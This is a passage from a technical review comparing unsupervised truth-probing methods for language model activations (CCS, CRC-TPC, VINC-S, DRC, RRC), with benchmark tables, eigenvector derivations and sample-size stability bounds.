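A method that needs no labels should be able to learn from every question, including hard ones that nobody can check. Mallen and colleagues tested this by training CCS and CRC-TPC on all examples from both Alice's and Bob's prompts, using correct labels only to choose the sign. The share of the gap that the methods recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and to 0.36 for CRC-TPC. AUROC fell from about 0.71 to 0.58 for CCS and to 0.65 for CRC-TPC.

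One possible reason for both declines is that the mixed data contains another feature that satisfies both objectives. In every pair, one member ends in the answer that the named person would give and the other doesn't. This feature matches truth for Alice but often doesn't for Bob. CRC-TPC involves no search, so its decline must come from the data and the objective. The extra decline for CCS could come from its loss or from the search, and the averages don't show which.

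Varied wording does even more damage. For Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues compared a single template, a random choice among at least ten different templates, and the same variety inside a standard frame that ends by asking whether the statement is factually correct. The shares of the gap recovered on Bob's hard questions were:

| Probe on pairs | Single template | Varied templates | Varied, in a standard frame |
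|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference in means | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CCS, trained on all examples | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| CRC-TPC, trained on all examples | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

With varied templates, both unlabelled methods fall to floor level, while logistic regression hardly changes. The activations evidently still encode truth, but the unlabelled methods now pick up some other property. A template can change the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations, which adds variance unrelated to truth. When the standard frame makes the last part of every prompt alike, CRC-TPC recovers completely. It then does slightly better when trained on all examples (0.67) than on Alice's easy ones (0.64), so extra unlabelled data isn't always harmful. These results come from one base model.

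The fine-tuning method matters less. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, the share rose from 0.53 to 0.58 for CCS and fell from 0.54 to 0.50 for CRC-TPC, averaged over every base model except the largest Pythia. Logistic regression on pairs fell from 0.76 to 0.69.

### The VINC-S weight sweep

VINC-S looks well suited to this problem, since its invariance term penalises directions along which paraphrases get different scores. EleutherAI tried many combinations of weights for invariance, negation consistency and supervision, with and without the variance term. It ran the sweep with varied templates and with templates in a standard frame, and scored each direction by its AUROC when transferred from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones.

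CRC-TPC and difference in means, both special cases of VINC-S, serve as the baselines. With standard frames and an average over all layers, the results were:

| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Variance on, negation consistency off | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.630 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.611 |

These figures are lower than the AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 in the probe comparison partly because they include layers with little signal. EleutherAI averaged over all layers because the choice of settings made little difference at the earliest informative layer, where almost any combination with the variance term on did well.

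The variance term was useful, which surprised EleutherAI because the term has no principled connection to truth. The result agrees with Schouten and Bloem's ablation of CCS, where the confidence term, which also favours high variance, nearly matched the full loss on its own. Supervision helped somewhat, but no more than variance and possibly a little less. Paraphrase invariance was at best slightly useful.

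Negation consistency lowered the score when EleutherAI counted all layers, although adding variance partly offset this. The result is odd for methods built on the idea that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It also raises a question about DRC, which keeps only the consistency term. Without that term, VINC-S no longer rewards a direction for giving the two statements in a contrast pair opposite scores, though the pairs still contribute through the final prediction.

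Every setting with variance and without consistency reached about 0.648, including one that uses no labels to find the direction. An unlabelled eigenvector can therefore slightly outperform difference in means on this benchmark, but the lead is only 0.018 and EleutherAI gives no margin of error. EleutherAI also chose the best settings by comparing their scores on this same benchmark. Because a group of settings reached the same score, the lead is less likely to come from luck in picking a single winner, but the group might not do better on other tasks. EleutherAI describes all the effects as small and concludes that the extra terms bring no convincing improvement over CRC-TPC or difference in means.

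The sweep has no CCS baseline, so it doesn't directly show whether VINC-S improves on CCS, as it was meant to. The probe comparison provides indirect evidence only at the earliest informative layer, where CCS and CRC-TPC tie and most VINC-S settings with variance do about equally well. A large advantage over CCS is therefore unlikely at that layer, but there is no similar evidence for the other layers.

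The benchmark's design may also favour some of these methods. The models were fine-tuned to answer right after the prompt, but the pair probes read activations one token later, after the answer, where the fine-tuning provided no examples. Mallen and colleagues and EleutherAI both name this mismatch as a limitation. It can't explain why CCS and CRC-TPC trail the supervised probes, because logistic regression uses the same activations and performs best. The mismatch could still affect which VINC-S terms seem useful.

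Fine-tuning each model to answer only one kind of question may matter more, because it could make the answer an unusually strong feature and so help any method that relies on variance. A general-purpose model has many other features that could vary more than the answer does. Mallen and colleagues warn that the fine-tuning probably overwrote some of the model's natural computation, and that their finding of a context-independent truth feature may not extend to ordinary models.

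### Later tests on newer models

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* compares CCS and CRC-TPC, but not VINC, on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. All probes use the layer where CCS works best on GSM8K, which if anything favours CCS, and the sign that gives the higher AUROC.

One experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model varies the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training data. If every solution is correct, the truth signal has the same sign in every pair, and in the simplified model of a contrast pair, centring removes it entirely. As expected, CCS and CRC-TPC both did much worse with this data than with balanced data. But when every solution was incorrect, both did at least as well as with balanced data, although centring should remove the signal here too. Perhaps the model recognises some wrong solutions more clearly than others, which would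 leave some variation along the truth direction, but the study doesn't test this.

Another experiment tests how well the methods detect malicious computer commands. Each example is a sequence of ten commands, and the training set is 50, 99 or 100% safe. When 99 or 100% of the examples were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when trained on the 50% safe set. Labelled examples of an easy task can thus be more useful than unlabelled examples of the real task, as they were in Quirky Models, but the advantage depends on the model.

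The study also checks whether probes are less confident about questions that have no right answer. It mixes GSM8K solutions with political opinions and measures

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G and P are the probe's scores for mathematics and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. A good probe would give correct and incorrect solutions very different scores and keep political opinions in the middle, for a value close to 1. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, the value is 0.5. None of the methods without labels for the task reached 0.6, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS partly sorted the examples by the dataset they came from, a wrong-feature solution that would go unnoticed if someone checked only the loss.

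On Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, the prompt asks whether a comment is sexually explicit. The answers from CCS and CRC-TPC matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. Here too, replacing the CCS search with an eigenvector did not make the probe answer the question in the prompt.

*MechELK* (2026) applies the quirky-model idea to Llama 3 and a later version of Mistral 7B. It describes the test set as 1,200 factual questions and reports the accuracy of the recovered answers instead of AUROC from easy to hard questions, so its scores cannot be compared directly with those for CCS, CRC-TPC and VINC-S.

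## Contrast measured relative to overall variance: DRC and RRC

In EleutherAI's weight sweep, variance and negation consistency are separate terms, and the user sets the weight of each. Schouten and Bloem argue that consistency has no meaning on its own and should be compared with the variance along the same direction. They propose two eigenvector methods that make this comparison, Difference-Relative Contrast (DRC) by subtraction and Ratio-Relative Contrast (RRC) by division.

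### A baseline for consistency

Let A = wᵀx⁺ and B = wᵀx⁻ be the scores of the two members of a pair. Their sum can be small simply because the activations hardly vary along w, as with the idle direction in the discussion of the CCS loss.

The variance of the sum is Var(A) + Var(B) + 2Cov(A, B). If partners' scores were uncorrelated, this would equal Var(A) + Var(B), which is wᵀSw, a natural baseline. The sum varies less than the baseline when partners tend to have opposite scores, and more when their scores tend to agree. The reverse is true of the difference A − B.

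By this standard the idle direction shows no contrast at all, because its sum varies exactly as much as the baseline.

### Comparing by subtraction

DRC subtracts the baseline matrix S from the covariance matrix of the sums, S + K, or from that of the differences, S − K:

(S + K) − S = K
(S − K) − S = −K.

In the first version, the best direction is the one along which the variance of the sum falls furthest below the baseline, which is the last eigenvector of K. In the second, it is the one along which the variance of the difference rises furthest above the baseline, which is the top eigenvector of −K. These are the same vector, because if Kw = λw, then −Kw = −λw, so the two matrices have the same eigenvectors in reverse order.

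DRC therefore maximises −wᵀKw, or −2Cov(A, B), over unit vectors. Unlike CRC-TPC, it leaves out the spread wᵀSw, so it does not select a direction for its large spread when the paired values A and B agree.

As with VINC-S, the solver must find the most positive eigenvalue, not the largest in magnitude, because shared content often gives −K large negative eigenvalues.

### Comparing by division

RRC divides by the baseline instead. It solves

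(S − K)w = λSw,

and takes the solution with the largest λ. This is a generalised eigenproblem, because there is a matrix on both sides. Multiplying from the left by wᵀ and rearranging gives

λ = wᵀ(S − K)w / wᵀSw = 1 − 2Cov(A, B) / [Var(A) + Var(B)].

The magnitude of twice the covariance never exceeds the sum of the variances, so λ lies between 0 and 2. λ is 2 if partners are exact opposites, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0 if they have identical scores. If A and B have equal variance, λ is one minus their correlation.

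Starting from the sums gives (S + K)w = λ′Sw. Any w that solves the first problem also solves this one, with λ′ = 2 − λ, so the order is again reversed.

To turn the problem into an ordinary one, Schouten and Bloem substitute w = S^(−1/2)u, where S^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives the inverse of S when multiplied by itself. The result is

−S^(−1/2) K S^(−1/2) u = (λ − 1)u.

This is DRC applied to whitened activations, which have the same total variance in every direction.

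Whitening also explains why stretching the axes has no effect on RRC. Suppose every activation x becomes Mx, where M is any invertible matrix and so can stretch single coordinates or directions that mix many of them. Then S becomes MSMᵀ and K becomes MKMᵀ. If w solves the original problem, w′ = (Mᵀ)⁻¹w solves the new one with the same λ and gives the same scores, since w′ᵀMx = wᵀx. RRC therefore avoids Burns and colleagues' objection to CRC-TPC, that the scale of a feature is partly arbitrary. DRC lacks this invariance because its eigenvalues grow with the square of the scale.

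### Two directions a probe might look for

Schouten and Bloem had hoped that the sum and difference versions would find different vectors. They distinguish between n, the direction that best classifies statements, and t, the direction along which to move an activation to turn a true statement into a false one. The two directions are the same if the model represents other features at right angles to t, but can otherwise differ.

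For example, let x⁺ = st + fu and x⁻ = −st + fu, where s is ±1 for truth, f is ±1 for an unrelated feature that x⁺ and x⁻ share, t = (1, 0) and u = (1, 1). The differences all lie along t and the sums along u, so a classifier that ignores the shared feature needs the direction n = (1, −1), which is perpendicular to u.

Schouten and Bloem conclude that their eigenproblems force n and t to be equal, because the sum and difference versions return the same basis. The methods still return different directions in this example. CRC-TPC returns t exactly, RRC returns n exactly, and DRC returns (1, −0.62), which is 32 degrees from t and 13 degrees from n. All three classify every pair correctly when one partner's score is subtracted from the other's. The choice matters more for single statements, because the score along n is always s or −s, but the shared feature cancels the score along t to zero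 in half the statements.

### Other routes to −K

When VINC has only its consistency term and one wording per cluster, its matrix is −γK, whose top eigenvector is the DRC direction. DRC is also the midpoint-displacement loss of Fry and colleagues at h = ½, where the two terms have equal weight and the spread S cancels. The values of h that best imitated CCS were much higher, so CCS seems to put far more weight on small midpoints than DRC does, even though Schouten and Bloem arrived at DRC by analysing CCS.

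A third route is Contrast-Consistent Reflection (CCR), which Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, proposed as a variant of CCS with more stable convergence. CCS tries to place partners at equal distances on opposite sides of a plane. CCR also requires each to be the mirror image of the other, by minimising the average of

‖x⁺ − (I − 2wwᵀ)x⁻‖

over unit vectors w. The matrix I − 2wwᵀ reverses the component of x⁻ along w and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is zero only if partners are opposites along w and identical in every other direction.

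As it stands, this loss has no eigenvector solution, but squaring each distance gives one. Expanding the square produces

‖x⁺ − x⁻‖² + 4(wᵀx⁺)(wᵀx⁻).

The first term doesn't contain w, so it has no effect on the best direction. The second term averages to 2wᵀKw, and the w that minimises it is the top eigenvector of −K. The closed-form version of CCR is therefore DRC. The requirement that partners match in all other directions, which seemed to make CCR stricter than CCS, ends up in the constant first term. Squaring does change the method slightly, by giving pairs with large errors more influence.

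Schouten and colleagues describe CCR's performance as similar to that of CCS, but on Llama-2-7b it was somewhat lower. They trained probes on statements that call an answer "correct" or "incorrect", with or without supporting premises before them. At the best layer for each probe, the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Premises in training | CCR | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | no | 63 | 71 | 93 |
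| EntailmentBank | yes | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| SNLI | no | 63 | 70 | 84 |
| SNLI | yes | 88 | 92 | 94 |

CCR trails CCS by 4 to 8 points, and both trail the labelled probe. Even if CCR converges more stably, it did not close the gap with the labelled probe here.

Statisticians in other fields have faced the same choice between subtraction and division. Contrastive principal component analysis finds directions with high variance in a foreground dataset A but low variance in a background dataset B, by maximising wᵀ(A − γB)w. The review *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) lists the need to tune γ by hand as one of the method's main limitations. If the pair differences are the foreground and the activations themselves are the background, the matrix is (S − K) − γS, and γ = 1 gives DRC. Fry and colleagues' h is the same tuning parameter, with γ = 2h. Salloum and Kuo's cPCA++ removes γ by maximising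 the ratio of the two variances, which gives RRC for the same foreground and background.

### Four features on separate axes

The differences between CRC-TPC, DRC and RRC are easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated and each has its own axis. S and K are then diagonal, and every axis is an eigenvector for all three methods. In the following example, both members of a pair have the same variance along each axis:

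| Feature | Variance of each member | Covariance between partners | CRC-TPC score | DRC score | RRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Background | 9 | 6 | 6 | −12 | 1/3 |
| Partial distractor | 4 | −1.5 | 11 | 3 | 1.375 |
| Perfect distractor | 4 | −4 | 16 | 8 | 2 |

The background could be the topic of the question, which partners mostly share. The partial distractor is a property that often differs between partners, such as how natural the text sounds. The perfect distractor takes exactly opposite values in every pair but is unrelated to truth. For the background axis, S is 9 + 9 = 18 and K is 2 × 6 = 12, so the scores are 18 − 12 = 6, −12 and 6/18 = 1/3.

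With only truth and background present, CRC-TPC chooses the background, because its large spread outweighs the agreement between partners. DRC and RRC choose truth.

When the partial distractor is added, both DRC and CRC-TPC select it over truth. DRC does so because the distractor has four times the variance of truth, which makes its covariance larger in magnitude even though its partners are only weakly opposed, with a correlation of −0.375. RRC still selects truth, which scores 2 against the distractor's 1.375. Halving the distractor's scale would reduce its DRC score to 0.75 and its CRC-TPC score to 2.75. DRC would then select truth again and CRC-TPC would again select the background, while the RRC scores would not change.

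With the perfect distractor, CRC-TPC and DRC both select the new axis, while RRC scores that axis and the truth axis equally. RRC's eigengap is therefore zero, and every mixture of the two axes is an equally good solution. A small imperfection in the truth signal would make RRC select the distractor axis. For example, if the covariance along the truth axis were −0.98 instead of −1, the truth axis would score only 1.98.

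Truth and the perfect distractor differ only in scale, so no method that ignores scale could separate them using S and K alone. Ignoring scale can also be a disadvantage. If truth had variance 4 and the perfect distractor variance 1, DRC would rank truth above the distractor, while RRC would still tie them.

### Accuracy against 30 CCS seeds

Schouten and Bloem tested both methods on the nine datasets for which they had trained CCS from 30 seeds, again with activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. At the answer token, the accuracies in per cent were as follows, with the minimum, median and maximum over the CCS seeds in the last column:

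| Dataset | DRC | RRC | CRC-TPC | CCS (lowest / median / highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| sp_en_trans | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| cities | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| amazon | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 / 94 / 94 |
| imdb | 87 | 87 | 87 | 86 / 87 / 88 |
| ent_bank | 84 | 86 | 82 | 84 / 86 / 87 |
| snli | 82 | 73 | 77 | 49 / 86 / 90 |
| copa | 53 | 52 | 54 | 51 / 55 / 68 |
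| rte | 50 | 50 | 49 | 46 / 50 / 61 |

At the period token, they were:

| Dataset | DRC | RRC | CRC-TPC | CCS (lowest / median / highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| comparisons | 93 | 94 | 56 | 92 / 92 / 92 |
| sp_en_trans | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 / 99 / 99 |
| cities | 99 | 99 | 51 | 98 / 98 / 99 |
| amazon | 93 | 93 | 53 | 92 / 93 / 93 |
| imdb | 89 | 88 | 87 | 87 / 88 / 89 |
| ent_bank | 89 | 90 | 86 | 48 / 93 / 94 |
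| snli | 87 | 87 | 81 | 81 / 85 / 93 |
| copa | 48 | 47 | 49 | 47 / 47 / 52 |
| rte | 58 | 56 | 58 | 45 / 57 / 68 |

In the first five rows of each table, CCS gives almost the same accuracy from every seed. DRC and RRC reproduce these results without a search, with accuracies within two points of the CCS median.

In the other four rows, DRC and RRC mostly score between the worst and best CCS runs. On ent_bank at the period token, CCS accuracy ranges from 48% to 94% with a median of 93%, while DRC has 89% and RRC 90%. Both methods do much better than the worst run but fall short of the median. On snli at the answer token, the median CCS run has 86% accuracy, compared with 82% for DRC and 73% for RRC.

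Whether this is an improvement depends on how one uses CCS. Both eigenvector methods beat a single run from a random start, which has an average accuracy of 82% on ent_bank at the period and 71% on snli at the answer token. But Burns and colleagues run CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. About half of all runs on ent_bank reach an accuracy of 93% or more, so ten runs would almost certainly include one that does. If low loss identifies such a run, CCS beats both DRC and RRC. The accuracy of the lowest-loss run would settle this, but Schouten and Bloem's comparison includes only the runs with the minimum, median and maximum accuracy, which can't be picked out without labels.

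The gain over CRC-TPC is clearer. At the period token, average accuracy over the nine datasets is 68.9% for CRC-TPC, 83.9% for DRC and 83.7% for RRC. Nearly all of the difference comes from comparisons, cities and amazon, where CRC-TPC is close to guessing. The pair differences on these datasets do contain truth, but as the second principal component on cities (97% accuracy) and amazon (92%), and the fourth on comparisons (94%). Schouten and Bloem suspect that the top component there is a direction with high overall variance, like the background axis in the example. At the answer token, where contrast is usually the main source of variation, the averages are 82.2% for CRC-TPC, 83.0% for DRC and 82.1% for RRC.

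All these results come from one layer of one model released in 2023. DRC and RRC also have only one figure per dataset, which a new seed wouldn't change but a new sample of questions might. This matters most for datasets like snli, where the gap between DRC and RRC is nine points at one token and zero at the next.

### Why consistency helped here and hurt in VINC-S

These results are hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's sweep, where the consistency term lowered the average over all layers and the best settings used variance without it. DRC keeps consistency and drops variance. Apart from its paraphrase averaging and preprocessing, it is one of the settings that the sweep's results suggest avoiding.

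Part of the explanation may be the token at which the probes read the activations. Dropping the variance term raised accuracy by 15 points at the period token but by less than one at the answer token. The Quirky Models probes read the answer token, so DRC should help little there. The fine-tuning may also have favoured methods that rely on variance.

This explains why variance helped in the sweep better than it explains why consistency hurt. EleutherAI also averaged over all layers, used LEACE and measured transfer from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, whereas Schouten and Bloem measured accuracy within each dataset at a single layer. A direction on which partners are strongly opposed in one setting may not transfer best to another. Testing the nine datasets at every layer, or the Quirky Models at a later token, would help separate these explanations.

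### PCA++ and the cost of dividing

Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, study a mirror image of this problem. Their pairs share a signal and differ in background, such as two images of the same digit on different patches of grass, and the aim is to find directions along which partners agree. (PCA++ is a different method from cPCA++, which needs a separate background dataset.)

Their simpler method, PCA+, takes the top eigenvectors of ½K, so it uses the same matrix as DRC but from the other end. PCA++ adds a constraint: the features it extracts must be uncorrelated and have variance one. This leads to the generalised eigenproblem

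½Kv = λCov(X⁺)v.

If both members have the same covariance matrix, Cov(X⁺) is S/2, and the solutions are the RRC solutions in reverse order. Replacing every x⁻ with −x⁻ turns K into −K, which converts one task into the other.

With unlimited data, PCA+ finds the signal, since a background that varies independently between partners has zero covariance. In a finite sample, it has some covariance by chance, and this grows with its variance. Wu and colleagues prove that a strong enough background then overwhelms PCA+. Take one signal with variance λ_A, one background feature with variance λ_B and noise with variance 1 in every direction, and let c be the number of dimensions divided by the number of pairs. As both numbers grow, the squared cosine between the PCA+ direction and the signal is at most

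2λ_A / √(λ_B c).

For λ_A = 10, λ_B = 10,000 and c = 1, this is 0.2, so PCA+ is at least 63 degrees from the signal. For PCA++, in the truncated form described below, the squared sine of the angle approaches

1 − (1 − c/λ_A²) / (1 + c/λ_A),

which doesn't depend on λ_B. With the same numbers it is 0.1, an angle of about 18 degrees. In an experiment with 5,000 pairs of images showing a 0 or a 1 on grass, PCA+ separated the digits only partly, while PCA++ separated them clearly, mostly along its first direction.

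This is evidence for dividing by the variance, but DRC is probably less vulnerable than PCA+. The two texts in a contrast pair are nearly identical, so most background features have positive covariance between them, which DRC penalises. A strong feature would have to vary almost independently between the two texts to mislead DRC in the same way. That is more plausible when the two answers are long and differ in many respects than when they are "Yes" and "No".

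Division has its own difficulty with small samples. The ratio requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, which may not exist in high-dimensional data, as *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) notes about cPCA++. For example, with 600 pairs of 4,096-dimensional activations from Llama-2-7b, the centred activations span at most 1,198 dimensions and the sums x⁺ + x⁻ at most 599. If the activations span all 1,198, there is a subspace of at least 599 dimensions in which the scores of every training pair cancel exactly. RRC gives every direction in it the maximum score of 2, however little the activations vary along it. Relative contrast was meant to rule out this kind of trivial consistency, but RRC fails to do so when there are too few pairs. DRC avoids the tie because it still gives the highest score within that subspace to the direction with the most variance.

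Wu and colleagues found the same instability. In simulations with 1,000 pairs, a signal variance of 10 and a background variance of 500, PCA++ became erratic once there were more dimensions than pairs. They fixed this by truncation, keeping only the leading principal components of the activations, and two were enough in this case. Truncation can also be applied to RRC, but it makes the result depend on variance again. In the four-axis example, S has the values 2, 18, 8 and 8, so keeping the three leading components would discard the truth axis before RRC is applied.

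## When truth is not the first eigenvector

CRC-TPC uses only the top principal component. At the period token, that component is nearly useless on three of Schouten and Bloem's datasets, although a lower-ranked component separates true statements from false ones well.

Schouten and Bloem classified statements with each of the first five principal components of the pair differences, on nine datasets and at two tokens. In ten of these 18 cases, the top component was the most accurate, with 81 to 100%. The table gives the other eight, in per cent:

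| Dataset | Token | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | period | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| comparisons | period | 56 | 52 | 56 | 94 | 55 |
| amazon | period | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| copa | answer | 54 | 71 | 52 | 60 | 50 |
| copa | period | 49 | 46 | 53 | 48 | 65 |
| rte | answer | 49 | 68 | 60 | 53 | 58 |
| rte | period | 58 | 66 | 51 | 59 | 51 |
| snli | answer | 77 | 59 | 77 | 60 | 56 |

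On cities, amazon and comparisons, one component carries nearly all the information about truth, and the others perform close to chance. At the answer token, truth is the top component on all three, so its rank depends on where the probe reads the activations.

The pattern is different on snli, where PC1 and PC3 both reach 77%. Scores along two principal components are uncorrelated across the pairs, so PC1 and PC3 probably don't capture the same signal. A direction that mixes them could do better than either, which may be why the best CCS run on snli reached 90%.

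Schouten and Bloem needed labels to find that truth was PC2 on cities and PC4 on comparisons. Picking the best of several components this way also slightly inflates the accuracy. On 200 test questions, the best of five useless components would average about 54%. The 92 to 97% on the first three datasets and the 71% on copa are far above that.

### Sentiment before truth on COPA

Each COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) question describes an event and asks which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. The two members of a contrast pair end in "choice 1" and "choice 2". At the answer token, DRC reached only 53%, but the best CCS run reached 68%. This suggests that the model represents the right answer to some extent, so Schouten and Bloem looked for what DRC had found instead.

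They read the examples with the largest scores along DRC's top eigenvector. Two of them are:

| Event | Option | Sensible answer? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests (effect?) | His guests were gracious | yes | −2.25 |
| | His guests went hungry | no | 3.23 |
| The smoke alarm went off (cause?) | I burnt my dinner | yes | 3.06 |
| | I lit a candle | no | −2.18 |

The sensible answer has the lower score in the dinner question and the higher one in the alarm question, so neither choice of sign gets both right. In both questions, the unpleasant option has the high score. When neither option is clearly more pleasant, the scores are close to zero. In a question about a burglary, for example, "the homeowners were asleep" scores 0.22 and "the security alarm went off" scores 0.13.

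Schouten and Bloem conclude that the top eigenvector encodes sentiment. All ten of the strongly scored examples they list fit this pattern, but they didn't test the eigenvector against sentiment labels. Sentiment often differs between the two options, and centring doesn't remove this difference because the unpleasant option is sometimes choice 1 and sometimes choice 2.

DRC's second eigenvector predicts the sensible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly more than the best of the 30 CCS runs. Schouten and Bloem think it is likely the truth direction. If so, CCS results may vary between seeds because the loss has one local minimum near truth and another near sentiment, and most seeds lead to the one near sentiment. Knowing what the less accurate CCS runs found would test this explanation, but they don't report it.

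Identifying the second eigenvector as the useful one requires labels. Reading examples doesn't remove this need, because the reader has to know which option is sensible, and the method is meant for questions where people may not know. However, choosing between two directions takes far fewer labels than training a probe with 4,096 weights. If one direction is 70% accurate and the other 53%, 50 labelled questions would identify the better one about 95% of the time, even if the same labels were also used to choose each direction's sign.

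### What the eigenvalues can diagnose

Schouten and Bloem suggest using the eigenvalues to check a dataset. If the pairs isolate one feature, the largest DRC eigenvalue should stand out. It does on amazon, where CCS gives the same accuracy from every seed. On copa, the two largest eigenvalues stand out and the rest are flatter. On snli, the eigenvalues decline more gradually and none clearly stands out. Across the nine datasets, the eigenvalues are more spread out where CCS is less reliable.

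This is a useful warning because it needs no labels. A user who saw the copa eigenvalues would have a reason to distrust the top eigenvector before acting on its answers. But the comparison is by eye, at one layer and one token, and gives no threshold for when an eigenvalue stands out enough.

A dominant eigenvalue means that partners differ in one consistent way, which need not be truth. If Llama-2-7b's activations did not encode which COPA option was sensible, the truth eigenvalue would shrink, only the sentiment eigenvalue would stand out, and the plot would look more like the amazon plot. Features that always occur together also appear as one direction. If the sensible option were always the pleasant one, truth and sentiment would combine into a single direction, and its eigenvalue would stand out even more.

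A gradual decline in the eigenvalues is ambiguous too. The pairs may differ in several features, or the model may encode truth along somewhat different directions for different kinds of question. With too few pairs, even pure noise can produce a spread of eigenvalues. DRC's eigenvalues grow with the square of the activations' scale, so only their relative sizes within one dataset are informative.

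### How far new data can turn the direction

Eigenvalues also determine how much one can rely on an eigenvector computed from a limited sample. Let A be the matrix that unlimited data would give, and Â the matrix from the questions at hand. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the angle θ between their eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a version that for the top eigenvector becomes

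sin θ ≤ 2‖Â − A‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Here ‖Â − A‖ is the largest factor by which the error matrix Â − A stretches any vector, and λ₁ − λ₂ is the eigengap of A. The usual version of the theorem mixes eigenvalues of A and Â in the denominator. Because the new version holds for any two symmetric matrices, A and Â can swap roles, so a researcher can use the eigengap of the sample matrix Â instead.

For an error of 0.1, the limits are:

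| Eigengap | Limit on sin θ | Largest possible angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 6° |
| 1 | 0.2 | 12° |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 24° |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 53° |
| 0.2 or less | 1 or more | 90° |

Halving the eigengap doubles the bound on sin θ, and once the bound reaches 1, the theorem no longer rules out any angle. The actual rotation may be smaller than the bound allows. Yu and colleagues give an example with eigenvalues 3 and 1 in which sin θ is half the bound, so a bound that covers every kind of error can't be much tighter. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (2025) derives a bound that works better with smaller gaps when the error is uncorrelated with the original matrix, as random sampling error might be.

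In the four-question example for CRC-TPC, truth had variance 4 and a competing property had variance k². With k = 1.9 the competing variance is 3.61, so CRC-TPC would find truth given unlimited data. Suppose instead that a researcher has 200 questions, and that the pair differences along the two axes are normally distributed and uncorrelated. In about 23% of such samples, the competing property happens to vary more than truth, and the top eigenvector lies closer to the wrong axis. With 2,000 questions this happens in about 1% of samples. Repeated runs on the same 200 questions can't reveal the problem, but computing the direction separately on each half of the data might.

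Wu and colleagues derive a similar limit for PCA+, the mirror image of DRC, with the variance of the weakest signal in the denominator instead of the eigengap. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the numerator shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so halving the limit takes about four times as many pairs. The numerator also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, a disadvantage for probes on activations with thousands of dimensions.

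Two eigenvectors can be unstable even when the plane they span is stable. For a group of eigenvectors, the theorem uses the gap between their eigenvalues and the remaining ones, not the gaps within the group. With eigenvalues of 1.2, 1.1 and 0.3 and an error of 0.1, the top eigenvector could rotate by any angle, but the plane of the top two could tilt by at most 21 degrees. COPA may be such a case, since its two largest eigenvalues stand out from the rest. In a new sample, the top two eigenvectors could mix sentiment and truth differently, or reverse their order, while spanning roughly the same plane. A few labels could then select a direction within that plane.

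### When RRC has no single answer

RRC can lack an eigengap if there are too few pairs, as in the earlier example with 600 pairs from Llama-2-7b. The general case follows from counting dimensions, which Schouten and Bloem do not do in their derivation.

Let a = X⁺w be the list of scores that a direction w gives to the first members of N pairs, and b = X⁻w the list for the second members. Because of centring, each list sums to zero, which leaves N − 1 numbers in each that can vary freely. Suppose the activations have at least 2(N − 1) dimensions and are in general position, meaning that centring is the only source of linear dependence between them. Then for any two lists a and b that sum to zero, some direction w produces exactly those scores. RRC maximises

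λ = ‖a − b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²),

which equals 2 exactly when b = −a. Any list a that sums to zero will do, so the eigenvalue 2 occurs N − 1 times. By the same argument, the eigenvalue 0 occurs N − 1 times, for b = a, and there are no others. (Along directions in which no activation varies, the ratio is 0/0.) The eigenvalues are the same for any dataset of this size, so they contain no information about it.

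With four pairs, for example, the scores of the first members could be (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) or (1, −1, −1, 1). Up to sign, these are all the ways to label two answers "Yes" and two "No". Each has a direction with λ = 2, but at most one of them is right. The same holds for any larger number of pairs, so on its training data RRC can't distinguish the correct answers from any other balanced set of answers.

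If the number of dimensions d is between N − 1 and 2(N − 1), the eigenvalue 2 occurs d − (N − 1) times. For Llama-2-7b, where d is 4,096, the full tie occurs with up to 2,049 pairs, and exact cancellation occurs with up to 4,096.

The same effect occurs in canonical correlation analysis, which looks for one direction in each of two datasets so that the scores along them correlate as strongly as possible. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) notes that if two datasets have m and n dimensions but only M samples, with M less than m + n, then m + n − M of the sample correlations are always exactly one, so the largest correlations give no information about the population. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) explains these perfect correlations by the fact that two subspaces must intersect if their dimensions add up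 to more than that of the space containing them.

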